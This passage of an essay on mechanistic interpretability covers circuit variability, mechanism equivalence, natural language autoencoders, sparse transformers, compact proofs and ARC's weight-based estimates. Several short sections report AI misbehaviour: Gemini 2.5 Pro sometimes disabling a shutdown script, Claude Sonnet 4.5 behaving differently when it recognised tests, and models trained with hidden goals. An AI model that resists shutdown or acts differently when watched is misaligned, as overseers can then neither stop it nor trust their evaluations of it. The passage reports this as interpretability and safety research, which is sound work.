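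Geiger and colleagues justify limits more generally. If we only want to control one fixed behaviour, even a very complicated mapping lets us do that, and it is hard to see what more we could demand. But we usually want to predict what a network will do in new cases, and a mapping helps with that only if it still works there. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

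This is the best of the proposed justifications because it gives researchers something to check. But the new cases have to differ from the original ones in a way that matters, since the same kind of map worked on unseen sentences when the names were familiar. Prediction also cannot help when all the inputs are known in advance, as with binary XOR.

### Circuits that change with the analyst's choices

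Most researchers use one set of methods and report one circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined how much the result depends on choices that a competent analyst could defend. The study used GPT-2 small and the task with the two names, and varied seven choices, including the search method, the kind of ablation, the measure of success and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

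A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where it was mostly located (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was. Mahale then calculated the chance that two circuits led to different statements,

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where n is the number of circuits behind each statement and N is the total. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of circuits, named early layers, and the next, with 28.5%, named late ones. For half of all pairs of circuits, the overlap was 4% or less of their combined connections.

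| What the two analysts have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing required | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Wording of prompts | 72.3% |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with random circuits | 42.3% |

The table shows that circuit size matters most. About a third of the circuits had 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, while more than a quarter had 10,000, so they unsurprisingly led to different statements. Even with circuits of equal size, analysts would disagree more than a quarter of the time, but they would agree more often than if they had chosen connections at random.

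Mahale also compared the circuits' answers to check whether the circuits were different forms of one mechanism. Two circuits were either both right or both wrong on 60% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. This is evidence against a single mechanism behind all the circuits. But circuits of the least accurate sizes were right on only about 51% of examples, which weakens the evidence, because some of them hardly performed the task and may not describe any mechanism for it.

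### Different circuits that do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the search method fixed, changed the inputs, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The model's task was to continue a repeated sequence of words, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed control group. They then searched for a circuit three times per group in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

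Circuits from different bands overlapped by 37% to 76% on average, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points more. Someone who compared only the connections might still conclude that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words.

To test this, Makou and colleagues took the connections found in all five groups and added those found for only one band. If the added connections did something special for that band, they should have helped little with other words. The researchers measured

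transfer efficiency = average gain on the other groups / gain on the same band.

It ranged from 81% to 97%, so connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between bands also suggested that the representations were interchangeable.

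The circuits were not always interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of the more common words right, but circuits from the more common bands got only 71.7% of the rarer words right. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They also trained six small transformers that used different parts for two rules, and their method detected the difference. This makes it less likely that they missed a real difference between the frequency bands.

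The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Changing the prompts hardly affected Mahale's flip rate either. The large differences in flip rate came from the choice of method and circuit size, which Makou and colleagues kept fixed or varied only slightly. Makou's circuits also performed the task well, nearly all reaching at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, so the question of whether they share a mechanism is clearer.

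### When two mechanisms count as the same

Makou and colleagues treat circuits as equivalent if one can do the other's work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a more formal criterion: two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva, who wrote the study, estimate the answer from samples. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, then check whether a model's hidden activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If this happens in a share p of comparisons, the score is

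1 − |2p − 1|.

The score is 0 when a model's own variants are always closer and 1 when they are closer half the time, in which case the comparison does not distinguish the two groups.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on 600 transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Each was built to follow one of six known procedures, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. Pairs of transformers that followed the same procedure scored high. Pairs that followed different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, and pairs that combined a sorting procedure with a counting one scored 0.01. The score therefore reflected how similar the procedures were, even though all the transformers were at least 96% accurate.

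On the task with the two names, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the families. Earlier researchers who examined the circuits by hand had also found that the families differed. However, the method still requires a circuit to determine which parts can be safely altered.

The criterion also depends on which mappings we allow. Networks B and D responded differently when we swapped h1, so they have different mechanisms if each variable needs its own unit. But when the inputs add up to 0 or more, D's hidden values follow from B's:

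D's h1 = 1 − B's h1 + B's h2

D's h2 = B's h2.

If we allow linear maps with an added constant, networks B and D both implement "count the inputs and subtract twice any excess over one". Networks A and B remain different under these maps, because A separates 01 from 10 and B does not. Whether B and D share a mechanism therefore depends on which maps we allow. If we allow all maps, Sutter and colleagues' result implies that the criterion rules out almost nothing.

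### What to do about several accounts

One response is to accept more than one account. This is right when the accounts describe different levels of detail, as "Network B counts its inputs" and the full formula do, or when a network contains two copies of a part. It doesn't settle the cases that Méloux and colleagues counted as incompatible, because they deliberately compared explanations with the same goal and the same kind of simplification. They point out that one could still accept these explanations if each gives good predictions and control. That is reasonable for an engineer, but it means giving up the claim that any one of them describes the network's actual steps.

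Another response is to require stability. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if it holds in a large enough share of defensible analyses, such as 80%. The most common statement about GPT-2 held in 41.1%. Replacing the examples that define a behaviour with equivalent ones can also change the resulting circuit substantially, so *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees that a circuit will be stable.

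Stability is not enough to establish a circuit, although its absence is a good reason to distrust one. In Mahale's study, all circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did random sets of connections of that size, because the statement was too coarse to vary.

Researchers can also treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and report its uncertainty, for example as the share of repeated searches that select each connection. *Certified Circuits* describes research of this kind, in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits from one widely used method. Makou and colleagues kept the connections that most of their repeated searches selected, and accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

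This approach works well for random variation, but more data will not help a researcher choose between explanations that fit equally well. Suppose a search on the version of Network B with two copies of h1 always keeps one copy, chosen at random. Each copy will appear in about half of the searches, however many the researcher runs, and a rule that keeps only units found in most searches could discard both. The separate frequencies also do not show that either copy can replace the other, so the researcher would have to report that as well.

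## Which kind of explanation a purpose requires

When several accounts fit a network equally well, whether it matters which one is true depends on what the account will be used for. The table lists five common purposes.

| Purpose | Kind of account it needs | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs on familiar inputs | Functional | Fidelity on such inputs |
| Contesting a single decision | Functional, near that case | Whether the network's output changes when one fact changes |
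| Predicting outputs on new kinds of input | Structural, unless people can test the new inputs directly | Whether the described steps still hold there |
| Repairing a fault | Functional if new training data will fix it, structural if someone has to edit the weights | Whether the fault disappears without creating others |
| Certifying that a behaviour will not occur | A claim about outputs on every permitted input, which usually takes structural knowledge to prove | The proof |

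**Contesting a decision.** Suppose a lender's network rejects an applicant whose file lists the wrong income. The applicant needs to know whether the correct figure would have changed the result, and anyone who can run the network can find out by entering it. A surrogate may suggest which fact to change, but the test should use the network itself, because a surrogate can omit a feature that the network relies on. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) uses "functional interpretability" to mean understanding the function a model computes, as opposed to its inner workings. Räz argues that the function is probably the aspect of a model that affects the most people, since nobody can challenge a prediction without knowing what it is.

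**New kinds of input.** Networks A and C give the same outputs until an input is negative. Someone could predict how they would differ on negative inputs from their steps, but not from their earlier outputs alone. The explanation has to include whatever detail matters on the new inputs, though. The simplified transformers that Friedman and colleagues studied lost some information about nesting depth, so they failed on more deeply nested brackets. If examples of the new kind already exist, running the network on them is simpler and safer than predicting from an explanation.

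**Repair.** Suppose training had left Network B with h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), so that it wrongly returned 1 for (1, 1). The truth table shows the error but not which number to change. Either restoring the bias to −1 or changing the output weight from −2 to −4 corrects it. The two repairs give the same outputs on all four binary inputs but differ elsewhere. On (1, 0.75), for example, the first gives 0.25 and the second 0.75. Only the first restores the rule "subtract twice any excess over one". When the fault lies in the training data, a functional account is often enough. For example, someone who learns that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow can add photographs of wolves on grass to the training data.

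**Certification.** Three million random test runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in a million. They don't show that the rate is zero, or what it would be if the inputs came from a different distribution. A certificate has to cover inputs that nobody has tried, so it has to be derived from the weights.

### Whether an idealisation explains

Philosophers disagree about whether a surrogate gives any understanding of a network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using surrogates to explain high-stakes decisions. A surrogate that matched the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary, so a simpler surrogate must be wrong somewhere. Even one that nearly always matches the network may rely on different features. Rudin recommends building models that people can read instead, and argues that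 these are often just as accurate. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a field divided between those who think only models designed for explanation can be explained and those who think black boxes can be too.

Will Fleisher replied to this kind of objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Scientists routinely learn from models that misrepresent their subject. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still helps people understand why a sealed container may burst when heated. Fleisher argues that surrogates can help people understand opaque systems in the same way. Andrés Páez also defends simple interpretive models, but on different grounds. According to Erasmus and colleagues, Páez thinks that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible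 and that people can understand these systems without them.

Erasmus and colleagues reject the first half of that claim. They argue that a long deduction is harder to follow but still explains, and they extend this point to explanations based on statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms. They also hold that an explanation must map accurately onto the world, and that being satisfying or simple does not make something an explanation.

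A false assumption does not by itself make a model useless, as Fleisher rightly argues. But the gas law has two advantages over a typical surrogate. Physicists know which of its assumptions are false and roughly when that matters, such as at high pressure. Its idealised molecules also correspond to real ones, which do strike the walls of the container. A decision tree fitted to a network's outputs usually has neither advantage. It can still give genuine understanding of which inputs lead to which outputs, and Rudin's objection does not undermine that understanding. The objection does succeed against anyone who reads the tree's tests as the network's steps. "Network B counts its inputs" is a better parallel to the gas law because it simplifies something the network actually does.

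### Descriptions that identify without explaining

A method that Anthropic introduced in 2026, the natural language autoencoder, raises the same problem in a new form. It puts a language model's activations into English, using two altered copies of the model:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h in place of a word's embedding and writes a short description.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the vector, producing ĥ.
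3. Training adjusts both copies to make ĥ close to h.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average vector. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a system that always returns the average. For three Claude models it was about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a high reconstruction score shows that the description contains enough information to pick out the vector, but not that it correctly describes what the vector does. Suppose we describe Network B's three hidden vectors as "both inputs are 0", "the inputs differ" and "both inputs are 1". Each description goes with exactly one vector, so a reconstructor can recover all three and the score is 1. A reader would naturally conclude that Network B compares its inputs, which it never does. Three arbitrary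 words would score equally well. The real descriptions stay in readable English because the verbaliser starts from summaries written by Claude and training penalises it for drifting from that style, not because the score requires it.

The method's developers used other tests besides the score. In one, the descriptions indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The developers changed the word in the descriptions to "mouse", reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show a causal connection, but a causal connection may not settle which description is correct. In other tests, the developers studied descriptions of the model as believing it was being tested. A measure based on these descriptions changed as expected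 when the developers steered the model or made the prompts more realistic, but it would have changed in the same way if the underlying state tracked only how artificial a prompt was.

This criticism seems correct, and it matters most for anyone who reads a description as a report of what a model thinks. It matters less for fixing a model, because the description only has to suggest where to look. For example, descriptions of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which translated prompts were paired with untranslated answers. They could check the data directly, regardless of what the activations represented.

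### Useful results or complete understanding

Researchers who study networks' internals also disagree about which purposes to pursue. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) proposed judging methods by their results on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for a larger goal. Such a task can test understanding, as when some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it.

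In the leading example, Anthropic researchers exposed misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without needing a full account of the model. The model had shown no such behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector.

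*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also draws on the team's own disappointing results. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found that lower reconstruction error was a poor guide to their usefulness and that concrete tasks were a better one. It had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to generalize better to new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. However, sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they were not looking for.

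Researchers sometimes need no internal evidence because a functional explanation is enough for their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

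A member of OpenAI's interpretability team replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which compares behavioural tests to debugging by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, whereas a programmer with a proper debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. The essay also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. It maintains that complete understanding is a specific enough goal to measure, since every current method scores zero on the strictest existing tests, which leaves plenty of room for progress.

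One reader objected that a person cannot keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. This is a serious objection to claims of certainty, but partial knowledge of a mechanism can still be useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated sequences, led to better designs for another type of language model.

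The dispute continued in 2026. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability research now has to beat methods that avoid the work of studying internals, so only research that improves a score survives. In November, Barez and colleagues listed the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six orientations in the field. Much of the disagreement is about purposes. Proxy tasks suit questions whose answers people can check against a model's behaviour. They are much less suited to certification, where the two sides disagree about what is achievable. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda doubts that anyone will understand models well enough to give robust guarantees.

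### Networks with sparse weights

The ambitious side's main evidence is *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, a 2025 study by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as many parts as possible while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

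One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one hidden unit detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit is a structural approximation that someone can read and test part by part.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* contrasts these circuits, which contain about half a dozen units and attention channels, with the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues needed in GPT-2. Each of those heads has 64 channels, and their circuit did not explain the MLPs. The newer circuits also passed a somewhat harder test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over general training text instead of the task's own prompts.

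The comparison is encouraging, but it is uneven because GPT-2 already existed, whereas Gao and colleagues built their networks to be readable. In that respect, their work is closer to Rudin's advice than to explaining existing models. Sparse networks also take far more compute to train and run than ordinary ones of equal ability. The essay expresses the hope that researchers can link a sparse network to an existing one for a narrow range of inputs. They would then have to show that the two networks take the same steps.

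### Shorter proofs

Understanding a network's mechanism should make it easier to prove things about the network. Jason Gross and colleagues used this as a test of understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to return the largest of several numbers, then wrote computer-assisted proofs of lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. The crudest proof runs the network on every input, which takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs for four numbers from 0 to 63. A shorter proof has to use facts about the weights, such as that attention favours larger numbers, and bound the error from everything those facts leave out.

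Suppose we want to prove that Network A never returns more than 63 when both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 63. We could run it on all 4,096 pairs, or we could avoid those runs by noting that h1 and h2 are never both positive and that neither can exceed 63, so their sum cannot exceed 63.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was noise, meaning small irregularities in the weights with no apparent pattern. A short proof has to use the worst case for each irregularity, and the worst cases add up.

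*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, also from 2024, used the test to compare explanations of networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Its own explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier studies gave no useful guarantee. This comparison is more demanding than matching outputs because the proof has to hold for the actual weights. But a guarantee of 95% accuracy still allows one failure in 20, so it doesn't certify that a behaviour will never occur.

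### Estimates from weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replaces proofs with estimates. It holds that someone who can explain why a network performs well should be able to calculate how well it performs from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, shows how hard this is. One family of networks in the collection takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

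| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

For the smallest network, ARC worked out from the weights that the score depends on a0·x0 − a1·x1, where the values of a0 and a1 depend on the region. In two regions the network is right only if a0 and a1 are almost equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. This difference gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC also built a perfect version by hand. After it reads both numbers, its two hidden units hold exactly what Network A computes, which is the excess of each number over the other.

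ARC counts a network as fully understood if the explanation leaves no more surprise than training can account for. Each check that could have come out otherwise adds bits of surprise. For the smallest network, the signs and sizes of the weights added 14 bits, comparisons between a0 and a1 in four regions added 4, and the near-equality of a0 and a1 in the other two regions added about 22. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training applied.

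In the 432-parameter network, ARC could describe five of the 16 hidden units. One approximately holds the largest positive number before the latest one. ARC used this idea to design a network with 22 hidden units that reaches 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's units to it. The hand-built network therefore shows one way to do the task, but not how the trained network does it.

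Progress has been faster on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output when the inputs follow a normal distribution. We can calculate this average for Network A by hand. If x1 and x2 are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, then x1 − x2 is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. When z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, ReLU(z) averages σ/√(2π), so h1 and h2 each average 0.564, and the output averages 1.128. We would need about 7,300 runs to estimate this by sampling with a typical error of 0.01.

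In deeper networks, the values after a ReLU no longer follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore also track cumulants, numbers that describe how the values vary together and how far they depart from that curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best methods beat sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. They were especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as N sampling runs, one method estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than one in N with a relative error below 30%. This matters for certification, because sampling would probably never encounter such an event in that many runs.

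Depth remains a problem for methods like ARC's. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in the contest's first phase, which used networks with 32 layers, tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

AI systems can now do some related calculations. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a test of the reverse problem, in which an AI model, Astra, had to recover the averages and covariances of a small network's 12 inputs from its weights and stored statistics. Astra succeeded in all 20 cases without running the network. An exact solution was possible because the task specified that the inputs were normally distributed and the stored statistics were exact.

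The real goal is to handle trained networks, which the current method does not do. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method assumes only the simplest departures from a bell curve matter, whereas training can make particular complicated ones important. ARC hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which ones to track, and to update that advice at each step of training. People need not be able to read the advice, since ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the aim as full understanding by an algorithm instead of partial understanding by a person. The algorithm's estimate could help certify a network even if nobody could explain in words how the network works.
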